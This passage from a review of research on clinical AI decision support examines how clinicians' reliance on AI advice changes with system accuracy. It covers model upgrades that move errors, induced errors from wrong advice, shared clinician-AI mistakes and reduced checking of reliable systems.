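Readers could have switched more often with the better model without trusting it more, because the percentages combine switches to right and wrong answers, and people are more likely to switch when the AI is right. For example, readers might accept 70% of right suggestions and 38% of wrong ones from either model. If the better model were right in 90% of its disagreements with readers and the weaker model in 65%, readers would switch in 67% and 59% of disagreements, respectively, which are the percentages in the study. The percentages therefore don't establish that readers trusted the better model more, as Park suggested they did.

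The dermatology experiment avoids this problem. On 236 of the 364 images, both versions of the AI made the same suggestion. Dermatologists changed their list of diagnoses in 40% of these cases with the weaker version and 47% with the stronger one. Primary-care physicians did so in 54% and 61%. Since the images and the advice were the same, the seven-percentage-point difference in each group must have come from the physicians' experience of the AI on other images. The researchers had told the physicians only that the AI was not perfectly accurate, but each physician learned the correct diagnosis after every image.

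Reliance rose by seven points for a 37-point rise in AI accuracy, a slope of about 0.2. That is close to the slope Tajima fitted to lay people's choices. It is also far too small for reliance alone to increase total error, which would require reliance to grow faster than R/(p−A) in the formula for total error. Since p−A can't exceed 1, this threshold is at least R, which is at least 0.40 here. However, most of the physicians saw a few dozen images at most, and they might come to rely more heavily on a good system over months of use.

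The physicians in that experiment had to work out the AI's accuracy from experience, but clinicians in a hospital may instead have a figure from the manufacturer. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* separated these two kinds of information in its speed-dating experiments. In the first, 1,994 lay people each made 40 predictions with a model's help. The researchers told some of them that the model had been 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% accurate on earlier data, and gave others no figure. Everyone saw the same advice, so any difference in how often they followed it had to come from the figure.

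People followed the model more often when its stated accuracy was higher. Halfway through, they learned that the model had been right on 80% of the cases so far, and after that the stated accuracy had a smaller effect. In a second experiment, the stated accuracy still influenced people who learned halfway through that the model had been right every time, but it had almost no influence on those who learned that it had been right only 55% of the time. In a third experiment, observed accuracy affected people's trust regardless of the accuracy stated at the start.

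An exploratory analysis suggested that participants compared the model's record with their own and usually trusted it more if it had done better than they had. A bonus of ten cents per correct answer made no detectable difference, but the researchers warn that doctors making life-or-death decisions might behave differently. Clinicians may rely more on the stated accuracy than these participants did, because they often don't find out for months whether a diagnosis was right.

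*How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023) found that familiar analogies made a system's stated accuracy easier to understand, but did not necessarily improve how well people relied on its advice or their results.

*Comprehensive deep learning-assisted multi-condition analysis of knee MRI studies* (Vuskov, Hermans and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result from a small clinical study. Four radiology residents checked 50 knee scans for conditions such as torn ligaments and damaged cartilage, then checked them again at least four weeks later with the AI's yes-or-no answers already filled in. A green, yellow or red label showed how reliable the model was for each condition. When the AI disagreed with their earlier answer, the two least experienced residents changed to its answer 85% of the time for green conditions and 78% of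 the time for red ones. The red warning seems to have had little effect on them, perhaps because accepting a filled-in answer takes less effort than rejecting it.

Screen layout can matter as much as the AI's accuracy. Groh and colleagues also varied the order of the buttons that physicians used to respond to a suggestion. Moving the "update my top prediction" button from the top to the bottom lowered the accuracy of leading diagnoses by 12 percentage points for dermatologists and seven for primary-care physicians. By comparison, raising the AI's accuracy from 47% to 84% improved physicians' accuracy by about eight points. The button order affected whether physicians ranked a suggestion first, but not whether they used it at all.

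### When an upgrade moves the mistakes

Clinicians who have used a system for some time may also learn where it tends to fail. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) describe a hypothetical doctor who uses an AI system to predict which patients will need to return to hospital. The system is 95% accurate, and after a year she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a version that is 98% accurate but makes its mistakes on elderly patients. She doesn't know about the change, so she continues to trust its predictions for them.

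This could increase total error, as a hypothetical example shows. Out of 1,000 patients, the old version is wrong about 50. The doctor knows which kinds of patient to check and catches 40 of those mistakes, leaving 10. The new version is wrong about only 20 patients, but if they are all patients she no longer checks, she catches none of the mistakes. The number of uncaught mistakes doubles from 10 to 20, even though the AI makes 60% fewer errors.

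Bansal and colleagues tested the idea with a game. Online workers had to decide whether objects on an assembly line were defective, with advice from an AI that was right 80% of the time. They earned 4 cents for accepting correct advice and lost 16 cents for accepting wrong advice. They could also pay for a perfect answer, which left them with no gain or loss on that object. A worker who accepted all the advice would earn nothing on average, since 0.8 × 4 equals 0.2 × 16. To make money, workers had to learn where the AI failed, for example on blue squares, and pay for the answer in those cases. A worker who learned this perfectly would average 3.2 cents per object.

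After 75 of the 150 objects, some players received an upgraded AI that was right 85% of the time. For one group, the upgrade removed some of the old mistakes without adding new ones, so the AI might now fail only on small blue squares. These players did better than players with no upgrade. For another group, the upgraded AI failed on objects it had previously got right. These players did worse than players with no upgrade, even though their AI was more accurate, because they had to learn again where it failed.

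The payoffs explain why. In the worst case, the upgraded AI's mistakes all fall on objects that the player has learned to trust it with. If she keeps to her old rule, she still pays for answers on 20% of the objects and accepts the AI's advice on the other 80%. That advice is now right for 65% of all objects and wrong for 15%, so her average earnings fall from 3.2 cents per object to 0.2. If the remaining mistakes all fall on objects for which she already buys answers, she still earns 3.2 cents, and could earn 3.4 by learning which answers she no longer needs to buy.

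The game was deliberately unlike medicine. The researchers assigned the correct answers at random, so players could never spot a mistake by looking at the object. A radiologist can sometimes see that the software has marked a blood vessel, whatever she has learned about the software, which should protect her somewhat. But the players found out after every object whether they had been right, so they could quickly learn the new pattern. A clinician without this feedback might follow an outdated rule for much longer.

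Bansal and colleagues also measured how often retraining causes a model to make new mistakes. Their compatibility score is, of the cases the old version got right, the share that the new version also gets right. They trained models to predict deaths in hospital, reoffending and loan defaults, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The larger training set always improved the AUC, but the compatibility scores ranged from 40% to 76%. The lowest score came from a model that predicted hospital deaths and whose AUC rose from 0.68 to 0.77.

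Highly accurate systems will score much better than that, but their scores can be misleading. Suppose an update raises accuracy from 95% to 98%. In 1,000 cases, the old version gets 950 right and the new version makes 20 mistakes, so compatibility can't be lower than about 98%. Yet all 20 mistakes could be in cases the old version got right. A hospital would learn more from a list of the new mistakes, sorted by type of patient, than from the score.

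Developers can reduce the problem during training by adding a penalty whenever the new version fails on a case that the old one got right. In experiments with logistic regression, a moderate penalty made the new version noticeably more compatible with the old one with little loss of accuracy, while a heavy penalty reduced accuracy more.

### Wrong advice from better and worse systems

Two cases from the chest radiograph study show how AI can correct a radiologist's error or cause one. A radiologist with 16 years' experience judged a 71-year-old man's radiograph to be normal, then changed the reading when the more accurate model marked a possible cancer. The man had a 6.8 cm tumour. Another radiologist, with 17 years' experience, correctly marked a cancer on a 65-year-old man's radiograph, but withdrew the diagnosis after the less accurate model rated the radiograph normal.

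The elbow study by Rozwag and colleagues is unusual in reporting enough data to count both corrected and induced errors for two models. It gives the average number of errors each radiologist corrected and the difference between corrected and induced errors, so the number of induced errors can be calculated. With the better model, each radiologist corrected about 4.4 errors in 120 cases and made about 1.8 new ones. With the weaker model, each corrected 2.4 and made 2.9. The better model was wrong on 21 cases and the weaker one on 37, so about 8% of each model's mistakes led to induced errors. On this evidence, a better system induces fewer errors because it makes fewer mistakes, not because clinicians are better at resisting them. But these percentages are based on averages of only two or three induced errors per radiologist, so the true values could differ considerably.

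The knee study allows a similar calculation because Vuskov and colleagues report how often the residents disagreed with the AI, how often they changed to its answer, and how many of those changes were right. Each answer was yes or no, so a wrong change always replaced a right answer. The table gives the rounded results per 1,000 answers.

| Residents | Reliability of the AI for the condition | Answers changed to match the AI | Corrected errors | Induced errors |
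|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | Low | 320 | 160 | 160 |
| Inexperienced | Moderate | 256 | 192 | 64 |
| Inexperienced | High | 213 | 151 | 62 |
| Experienced | Low | 172 | 81 | 91 |
| Experienced | Moderate | 128 | 78 | 50 |
| Experienced | High | 86 | 52 | 33 |

For the inexperienced residents, the AI's advice on low-reliability conditions caused as many errors as it corrected. On high-reliability conditions, they accepted a larger share of the AI's suggestions, but the advice caused far fewer errors. About three in ten of the changes they accepted on high-reliability conditions were still wrong.

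The comparison is limited because it involves only four residents and compares different medical conditions, not two systems on the same condition. The AI was least reliable on subtle problems such as worn cartilage, which are also hard for people to judge. The two sessions were also weeks apart, so the residents would probably have made some of the changes anyway on a second look.

Physicians in the dermatology experiment seemed better at resisting wrong advice. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, they replaced a correct leading diagnosis with it in fewer than 2% of observations. But primary-care physicians had a correct leading diagnosis in only about 13% of cases. If the 2% is a share of all observations with wrong advice, they could have lost up to about 15% of their correct diagnoses. Groh and colleagues also combined the two versions of the AI in this figure, so it doesn't show whether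 physicians were less likely to resist wrong advice from the more accurate one.

Much older experiments on breast screening looked at errors of omission. In *Soft-copy mammographic readings with different computer-assisted detection cuing environments* (Zheng, 2001), seven radiologists read 209 digitised mammogram images with software marks of varying quality. The marks covered either 90% or 50% of the abnormalities, with an average of either 0.5 or 2 false marks per image. The radiologists performed better with the best marks than with no marks, but their performance fell as the marks got worse. Poorer marks also led them to miss more abnormalities in unmarked areas.

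A follow-up using the same scheme, *Detecting abnormalities in noncued areas of digitized mammograms* (Poller, Zheng and colleagues, 2002), had one radiologist ignore every marked area and search only the rest of the image. He found 76% of the abnormalities when there were no marks, but only 43% to 60% of the unmarked ones when there were marks elsewhere. The abnormalities that software misses may be harder to see, which could explain part of the difference. He also found fewer of the unmarked abnormalities when there were 2 false marks per image than when there were 0.5. Difficulty is a less convincing explanation for that result, and presumably the extra marks distracted him.

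Radiologists made fewer of these misses when the marks were better, which suggests that complacency was not the main cause. If it had been, better marks should have led to more misses, since they give a radiologist more reason to stop looking elsewhere. But the radiologists used the marks only for the length of an experiment, and even the best software missed one abnormality in ten, so they had little reason to become complacent.

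The later experiments have a similar limitation, because none of their systems was right more than 90% of the time overall. Clinicians might check the output of a 98% accurate system quite differently. Such a system is also harder to study, because it would make only two or three mistakes in a set of 120 ordinary cases. Researchers can add more cases that the AI gets wrong, but then its accuracy in the experiment is no longer 98%, and participants who receive feedback may notice.

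A more accurate model's remaining mistakes may also be harder to catch. The published figures for the chest radiograph study fit a split in which 11 of the better model's 14 mistakes were on hard radiographs, compared with 13 of the weaker model's 28. A reader trying to catch the better model's mistakes will therefore often have to do so on images where she is least sure of her own judgement.

In a direct test, two groups of clinicians would see the same wrong advice on the same cases, with one group used to a moderately accurate system and the other to a very accurate one. The dermatology experiment comes close to this. Among the 236 images on which both versions agreed, the suggestion must have been wrong on roughly 60. Groh and colleagues report how often physicians changed their diagnoses across all 236, without separating right suggestions from wrong ones, but they have made the data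 available to check. If the seven-point increase applied equally to the wrong suggestions, a patient whose photograph both versions misclassified would be worse off if the physician had the more accurate one. Far fewer patients would receive wrong advice, though, because the more accurate version makes less than a third as many mistakes.

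## What clinicians do when the AI is wrong

To learn how clinicians respond to an AI's mistakes, researchers usually invent the advice, tell participants that it comes from a working system, and make it wrong on some of the cases. Most of the experiments below took place before 2025. The age of the software matters less here than in a test of AI accuracy, because the researchers supplied the errors. However, clinicians may well expect more of AI now.

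### How far accuracy falls

The most direct way to measure the effect of wrong advice is to have the same clinicians judge the same cases with and without it. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, did this with 90 chest radiographs, half of them from patients with lung cancer. Radiologists read the whole set four times between September 2020 and January 2022, at least a month apart, and decided each time whether each patient needed a follow-up CT. In the first session they worked alone. In the other three, each radiograph was labeled "normal" or "abnormal". The radiologists believed these labels came from an AI program, but Atalay had chosen them. He made 12 of them wrong, labeling four patients with cancer normal and eight patients without it abnormal.

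Working alone, the radiologists missed those four cancers in 2.7% of readings. When the AI wrongly called the cases normal, they missed the cancers in 21% to 33% of readings, depending on how the researchers presented the AI's verdict. For the eight patients without cancer, they requested an unnecessary CT in 51% of readings when working alone and in 80% to 86% after a false alarm. Bernstein and colleagues cite an earlier mammography experiment by Alberdi and colleagues, in which readers found the cancer in 46% of readings without software and in 21% when the software had missed it.

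In Bernstein's experiment, the AI's errors increased missed cancers and false alarms by similar amounts, but its false alarms overturned a much larger share of the radiologists' correct decisions. In the session with the largest losses, false "normal" results reduced the share of correct readings for patients with cancer from 97% to 67%, a loss of about three in ten correct decisions. False "abnormal" results reduced the share for patients without cancer from 49% to 14%, a loss of about seven in ten. The radiologists may have considered an unneeded scan a smaller risk than a missed cancer. These estimates are rough because the analysis covered only five radiologists, and the figures for missed cancers come from 20 readings per session.

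The researchers also varied what they told radiologists about record-keeping. Radiologists went along with 86% of the AI's false alarms when they believed its verdicts would stay in the patient's file, and with 80.5% when they believed the researchers would delete them. They also missed fewer cancers when they expected deletion (27% instead of 33%), but that difference could have been due to chance. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that radiologists see agreement as the legally safer choice when the AI's verdict is on file. Nobody could sue over the readings in this study, so the pressure to agree may be stronger in a hospital.

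In the last session, the AI's results were still kept on file, and a box marked the suspicious area on every radiograph that the AI called abnormal. The radiologists missed an average of 21% of the four cancers instead of 33%, even though the AI had called those radiographs normal and they had no box. The boxes may have saved the radiologists effort on the marked radiographs and left them more attention for the unmarked ones. Practice could also explain the improvement, because this session always came last.

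A much larger study, *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025), found a much smaller loss. It tested 223 dermatologists between June and September 2023. Each dermatologist rated 24 images of skin lesions on a slider from 0 (definitely benign) to 100 (definitely malignant), then saw the AI's rating and could change their own. The researchers told participants that the AI was 80% accurate and set it to be wrong on five of the 24 images.

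The dermatologists' accuracy fell from 51% to 44% on images where the AI was wrong and rose by 3 percentage points on images where it was right. They abandoned 82 of 569 correct answers (14%) after seeing wrong advice, but kept 1,245 of 1,384 wrong answers (90%) after seeing right advice. Overall, their errors fell only from 1,930 to 1,876 out of 5,352 answers. Copying every suggestion would have left 1,115. Under-reliance caused far more of these dermatologists' errors than over-reliance did. Those who said they trusted the system more were more willing to accept its advice, whether it was right or wrong.

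The scoring affects these numbers somewhat. Küper and colleagues counted any answer from 41 to 60 as wrong, so a dermatologist who moved from a correct 65 to an undecided 55 made an induced error. One who moved from 95 to 65 did not, even though the AI had lowered her confidence by 30 points.

In mammography, *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023) found a far wider gap. The study asked 92 radiologists to give each breast on 15 mammograms a BI-RADS grade. The supposed AI offered 30 grades, eight of them wrong (four too high and four too low). Radiologists had to click a button to see the suggestion, and did so in 84% of cases. They chose the right grade 78% of the time when the suggestion was right and 28% of the time when it was wrong. The paper's agreement rates imply that, when the AI was wrong, radiologists gave the same wrong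 grade about 64% of the time.

The gap of 50 points is probably larger than the effect of the wrong advice, because no group read the mammograms without AI and the breasts with wrong suggestions may have been harder to grade. In the dermatology study by Küper and colleagues, accuracy was 70.5% with right advice and 43.9% with wrong advice, a gap of nearly 27 points. But the dermatologists were already 16 points less accurate on the images paired with wrong advice before they saw any advice, and the wrong advice lowered their accuracy by only 7 points. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (2026) makes the same kind of comparison as the mammogram study. Its participants were right 62.5% of the time when the software suggested the correct diagnosis and 40% when it did not.

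The same problem arises with written advice from language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a preprint, describes a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do and how to evaluate their output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, which newer models have since surpassed. The control group could consult the model's unmodified recommendations, which the preprint calls error-free. The researchers inserted errors into the other group's recommendations for three of the six cases.

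Three physicians scored each participant's reasoning without knowing which group the participant was in. The control group scored 84.9% and the group whose AI advice contained errors scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. The control group got the leading diagnosis right in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the other group. Those averages include the three cases on which both groups had sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the gap in correct leading diagnoses on the other three was about 29 points. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice was presumably larger. The trial can't show whether the physicians would have done better with no AI, since everyone had access to it.

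### Errors that fall on one group of patients

In most of these experiments, the wrong advice was unrelated to the kind of patient, but a real system's mistakes often cluster in particular kinds of patients. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) studied this problem in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. Between April 2022 and January 2023, hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states read descriptions of nine patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause in each case was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The Hospitalist reports that the researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see AI predictions with explanations and 231 to see the predictions alone.

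Some of the predictions came from deliberately biased models, which based the diagnosis on a characteristic that should not have settled it. One gave every patient aged 80 or over a high probability of pneumonia. Such a model can be accurate for younger patients, but it will also predict pneumonia for an 85-year-old whose lungs are full of fluid from heart failure. A hospital's model could learn the same rule by accident if most of the very old patients in its training data had pneumonia. Clinicians would not easily notice, because pneumonia is common at that age and no single prediction would look absurd.

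Standard predictions raised the clinicians' accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, and biased ones lowered it by 11.3. A hospital could therefore install a biased model and still see its clinicians' average accuracy improve. Suppose they make 1,000 assessments, 100 of them on patients over 80, for whom the model is biased. At the study's rates, the standard predictions would add about 26 correct assessments among the other 900, and the biased ones would remove about 11 among the 100. The total would rise by about 15, but clinicians would assess the patients over 80 less accurately than they would with no AI. Average accuracy would fall only if more than about one assessment in five came with a biased prediction.

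The explanations were images meant to show which parts of the chest X-ray had influenced the prediction. In principle, a clinician could recognise a biased model if the image highlighted areas irrelevant to pneumonia. Accuracy rose by 4.4 points when clinicians saw standard predictions with explanations, but when the predictions were biased, the explanations did not restore the accuracy lost. Sarah Jabbour, who led the study, says in Michigan Medicine's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that explanation tools still need a lot of work. In the mammography study, Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues likewise found no significant difference between radiologists who could open a heatmap and those who could not.

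### Why the losses differ

| Study | Compared with | Change in correct answers (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Bernstein and colleagues, patients with cancer | Same readers and images, no AI | −18 to −30 |
| Bernstein and colleagues, patients without cancer | Same readers and images, no AI | −29 to −35 |
| Küper and colleagues | Same readers and images, moments earlier | −7 |
| Jabbour and colleagues | Clinicians' accuracy without AI | −11 |
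| *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, leading diagnosis | Other physicians with unmodified advice; only half the cases had errors | −14 |
| Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues | Other breasts, with right suggestions | −50 |

The studies' results vary partly because they used different comparisons. The rest of the variation must come from differences in the tasks, the advice and the clinicians.

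Bernstein's radiologists lost most of their correct answers on the patients without cancer, while Küper's dermatologists lost one in seven on the lesions that the AI got wrong. The timing of the AI's verdict is a more likely reason for this difference than the difficulty of the cases. The dermatologists had to commit to an answer first, whereas the radiologists saw the verdict in the corner of the image, and heard the experimenter read it aloud, before they had given any answer. Difficulty does not explain much of the difference because, without the AI's verdict, both groups were right about half the time on these cases.

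Another study of skin lesions allows a rough comparison. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024), clinicians were asked to tell melanomas from harmless moles. They diagnosed the same lesions twice, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI that explained its answers. They had therefore given an earlier answer but did not have to contradict themselves on the spot. *Reply to: False conflict and false confirmation errors* (Wies, Hauser and Brinker, 2024) gives the counts for 109 of these clinicians.

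| First answer | AI | Final answer | Küper and colleagues (first answer moments before) | Chanda and colleagues (first answer weeks before) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 2,847 | 795 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 6 | 58 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 487 | 82 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 82 | 64 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 139 | 199 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 1,245 | 160 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 3 | 19 |
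| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 543 | 131 |

When the AI was wrong, clinicians in the melanoma study changed 64 of their 146 correct diagnoses to wrong ones (44%), three times the share among Küper's dermatologists. When the AI was right, they corrected 199 of their 359 mistakes (55%), compared with 10% in Küper's study. Overall, the AI reduced their errors from 509 to 413 out of 1,508, an improvement of about 6 percentage points, compared with 1 in Küper's. Committing to an answer seems to protect clinicians from bad advice partly because it makes them ignore advice in general.

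Some of the difference comes from inconsistency. People who diagnose the same lesion twice, weeks apart, sometimes change their minds for no particular reason. In the melanoma study, clinicians abandoned 58 of 853 correct diagnoses (7%) even though the AI agreed with them. The dermatologists in Küper's study did this with 6 of 2,853. So a few of the 64 induced errors in the melanoma study would probably have happened without wrong advice. The studies also differed in their scales and explanations, so timing may not explain all of the difference.

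The mammography results offer little evidence that clinicians reject advice more often when it is badly wrong. Six of the eight wrong suggestions were off by one BI-RADS grade and two were off by two, and the radiologists' own errors were largest on the two breasts with the larger mistakes. They did ignore one suggestion, which graded a left breast too high, so they were not copying the AI blindly. The direction of the AI's error may matter more than its size, since their decisions matched the error in 73% of cases when the AI graded too low and 58% when it graded too high. Bernstein's radiologists showed the opposite pattern, perhaps because they were deciding whether to order one more scan, where caution favours saying yes, whereas a BI-RADS grade is a judgement on the image.

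Language models may make wrong advice seem more plausible because they give reasons along with the answer. NEJM Clinician calls this a "fluency trap". Sánchez considers it a reasonable concern but found no study that had tested it directly. To test it, researchers would have to give physicians the same wrong diagnosis with and without the persuasive text, which the 44-physician trial did not do.

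Clinicians' expectations probably matter too. In a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, the AI was right on all of the first ten images. After that, even very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82% when the AI was right to 46% when it was wrong.

### When the clinician and the AI make the same mistake

In a false confirmation, the clinician is already wrong and the AI makes the same mistake. For example, a dermatologist mistakes a melanoma for a harmless mole, and the software also classifies it as a mole. With a second opinion that matches her own, she sends the patient home.

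In the melanoma study, 131 of the 413 errors that remained with AI were cases where the clinician was already wrong and the AI was wrong too, about twice as many as the 64 that wrong advice induced. In Küper's study, dermatologists stayed wrong alongside the AI 543 times, over six times as often as its advice led them to abandon a correct answer. Some of those 543 first answers were undecided rather than wrong.

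Comparing clinicians' accuracy with and without AI doesn't reveal false confirmations, where the AI agrees with a clinician's mistake, because the answer is wrong both times. The AI does harm in these cases only if the clinician would otherwise have caught the mistake, for example by looking again or asking a colleague. There is some evidence that the AI's agreement makes this less likely. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, an eye-tracking study with 76 dermatologists, found that they looked at more points on the image when they disagreed with the AI. But they also looked at more points on complex lesions, and disagreement may simply be more common with those.

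Wrong advice can also make clinicians more confident, which gives them less reason to seek a second opinion. In *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, a pilot study from 2021, general practitioners judged skin lesions before and after seeing invented AI advice. When the advice was wrong, correct diagnoses fell by 24 percentage points and correct management plans by 29, but the doctors' confidence rose by about 6 points.

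Some safeguards require clinicians to record their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's, and raise an alert if the two differ. This can catch many errors, but not false confirmations, where the AI agrees with a clinician's wrong diagnosis. In the melanoma study, the clinician and the AI disagreed on 505 of the 1,508 diagnoses, which would have triggered an alert. The clinician was wrong on 359 of these and the AI on 146. They agreed on the other 1,003, so there would have been no alert, although 150 of those diagnoses were wrong. Making the alert more sensitive would not help, because the two answers are identical. A more accurate AI would help, because it would disagree with the clinician on some of the errors they now share. The alert would also miss fewer errors on an open question with many possible diagnoses than on a choice between mole and melanoma, because two wrong answers can differ.

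The 150 shared mistakes are also more than chance would produce. The clinicians' first diagnoses were wrong 34% of the time and the AI was wrong 20% of the time, so if their errors had been unrelated, they would have been wrong together about 100 times. The clinicians and the AI tended to fail on the same lesions. Wies and colleagues describe their correctness as independent because the clinicians gave their first diagnosis without seeing any advice, but this shows only that neither influenced the other.

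Medical ethicists disagree about whether AI can replace a second doctor's opinion. *AI and XAI second opinion* (Rosenbacke, 2025) describes two positions. Kempt and Nagel would accept the AI as a second opinion unless it differs significantly from the first doctor's view. Jongsma and Sand want a second human opinion whether the AI agrees or not. The paper argues that the answer depends on how common false confirmations are, where the AI agrees with a doctor who is wrong. Its simulations suggest that they are very common in practice. One of its recommendations is that physicians decide before they consult the AI.

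Applied to the melanoma data, Kempt and Nagel's rule would send the 505 disagreements to a second doctor and leave unreviewed the 150 mistakes that the clinician and the AI shared. Jongsma and Sand's rule would send all 1,508 cases, adding 1,003 reviews for a chance to catch those 150 mistakes, or about seven reviews per mistake. That seems reasonable for a possible melanoma, though the same lesions may well mislead a second doctor. The number of reviews per mistake would be far higher in a screening programme where the clinician and the AI are seldom wrong together.

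### Rosenbacke's critique and the reply

In a 2024 comment on the melanoma study, Rosenbacke, Melhus and Stuckler argued that a single accuracy figure hides three types of error. In a true conflict error, the physician overrules a correct AI and stays wrong. A false conflict error is the same as an induced error, and the third type is false confirmation. They said most discussion concerns physicians who overrule a correct AI because they distrust a "black box". They also claimed that the best clinicians in the study lost accuracy with the AI, while it helped the weakest ones "stamp out" true conflict errors.

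Wies and colleagues, who had worked on the original study, agreed that the three errors deserve attention but thought the list incomplete, because physicians can also drop a correct diagnosis that the AI supports. Showing how often physicians err in a given situation also requires counting the cases that ended well. The team therefore reported all eight outcomes and used them to test Rosenbacke's claims.

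The 15 clinicians who had been more accurate alone than the AI did lose accuracy when they used it, and their errors rose from 26 to 38 out of 205 diagnoses. This result is weaker than it looks. Each clinician had diagnosed only about 14 lesions, so some of the 15 must have qualified through luck, and the group would probably have done worse on a second reading even without AI. The counts partly fit this explanation. With the AI, these clinicians abandoned 20 correct diagnoses, but the AI had agreed with them on 8 of those, so wrong advice can account for at most 12.

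Contrary to the claim about the weakest clinicians, they overruled a correct AI at least as often as everyone else did. Of the cases in which only the AI was right, 52 of 104 (50%) ended in a true conflict error among the 20 weakest clinicians, compared with 160 of 359 (45%) among all clinicians. Rosenbacke and colleagues were right that the AI helped the weakest group, whose total errors fell from 145 to 99 out of 272 diagnoses, although luck in the first reading may have exaggerated this improvement too.

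The explanations made little difference to clinicians' distrust of the black box. Clinicians overruled a correct AI in 170 of the 359 cases when it gave no explanation and in 160 when it did. *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool* (2026) has since used the same eight outcomes to sort oncologists' decisions about lung cancer, and reports results for experts and non-experts separately.

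## How a reliable system weakens checking

In the experiments with invented advice, clinicians used the system for a few sessions at most, but a hospital radiologist may work with the same software for years. At first she studies every head CT carefully, including those on which the software flags nothing. She comes to trust the software as it turns out to be right month after month. She rarely finds anything on a second look, so she spends less time on it or skips it. When the software eventually misses a small bleed, she examines that scan less carefully than she would have in her first week.

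In the speed-dating and dermatology experiments described earlier, people followed a system more readily after seeing it do well. But a run of correct outputs is weaker evidence of accuracy than it may seem. A system that is right 98% of the time has a 36% chance of getting 50 cases in a row right, and one that is right 95% of the time still has an 8% chance. The more accurate the system, the more cases clinicians have to check to find each mistake.

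The last step, in which the radiologist checks the rare error less carefully, has three possible causes. She may decide that a second look isn't worth the time. She may look at the scan but miss the bleed because her attention has drifted. Or she may notice a faint bright patch and dismiss it because she now needs stronger evidence to believe that the software is wrong. The cause matters because paying her for accuracy might change how she spends her time, but it would not stop her attention from drifting.

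### Saving effort

In several of the theoretical models described earlier, it is sensible to check a good adviser less. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua developed a version in which a person decides case by case whether to check, and tested it on professional recruiters.

In the model, a recruiter decides whether a candidate is good enough to interview, and an AI gives each candidate a score between 0 and 1. If the AI is useless, good and poor candidates get the same spread of scores. As it becomes more precise, good candidates' scores cluster near 1 and poor candidates' scores near 0. The recruiter can follow the score, or she can spend effort C to learn for certain whether the candidate is good enough. A correct decision is worth 1 to her, so she examines a candidate only when the chance that the AI is wrong about that candidate exceeds C.

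She makes no mistakes with a useless AI, because she examines everyone, or with a perfect one, because she doesn't need to examine anyone. With an AI between these extremes, she accepts its verdict on candidates with very high or very low scores, and a few of those scores are misleading. Her accuracy therefore falls at first as the AI improves, then rises again.

Suppose half the candidates are good and C is 0.1. Dell'Acqua's equations then give these results per 1,000 candidates.

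| AI accuracy | Candidates she examines | AI errors | AI errors that get through | Share of AI errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,000 | 500 | 0 | 0% |
| 75% | 800 | 250 | 10.0 | 4% |
| 85% | 491 | 150 | 15.9 | 11% |
| 95% | 156 | 50 | 9.5 | 19% |
| 99% | 30 | 10 | 2.4 | 24% |

Every wrong decision in this model is an AI error that the recruiter didn't check, so the fourth column is also her total error. It peaks when the AI is about 85% accurate and then falls, but the share of AI errors that get past her keeps rising. When the AI misjudges a candidate, the error is about six times as likely to get past her if the AI is 99% accurate as if it is 75% accurate, although the 99% accurate AI misjudges far fewer candidates.

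The recruiter gains from every improvement in the AI because the effort she saves matters more to her than the decisions she gets wrong. In medicine, the clinician saves the effort but the patient suffers the consequences of errors, so a level of checking that is reasonable for the clinician may not be reasonable for the patient.

The rise in total error depends on the assumption that examining a candidate always reveals the truth. Dell'Acqua chose this assumption for simplicity and argues that the same tension would remain if effort made the recruiter more accurate but not perfect. But under the earlier formula for total error, relying more on the AI can raise that error only while the person's own judgement is better than the AI's.

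Dell'Acqua hired 181 freelance recruiters with at least a year's experience and had each of them review 44 résumés for a software job and pick out the applicants with strong mathematical ability. The résumés came from an OECD survey that had tested people's numeracy, so every decision had a correct answer, and recruiters could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. One group worked without AI. The other recruiters had an AI that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time or always, and they knew roughly how accurate it was. The first 12 résumés were practice, with feedback, and the remaining 32 counted. The table compares the two imperfect AIs with no AI, after statistical adjustment.

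| | No AI | 75% accurate AI | 85% accurate AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per résumé | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 |
| Decisions that followed the AI | – | 53% | 74% |
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% |
| Score from 1 to 10, weighted by confidence | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 |

Dell'Acqua's results give only limited support to the main finding, that recruiters with the better AI were less accurate. The two groups differed by one percentage point in correct decisions, which could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.5). The difference is clearer, though still borderline (p between 0.05 and 0.06), on the last measure, which gives more credit for confident right answers and less for confident wrong ones.

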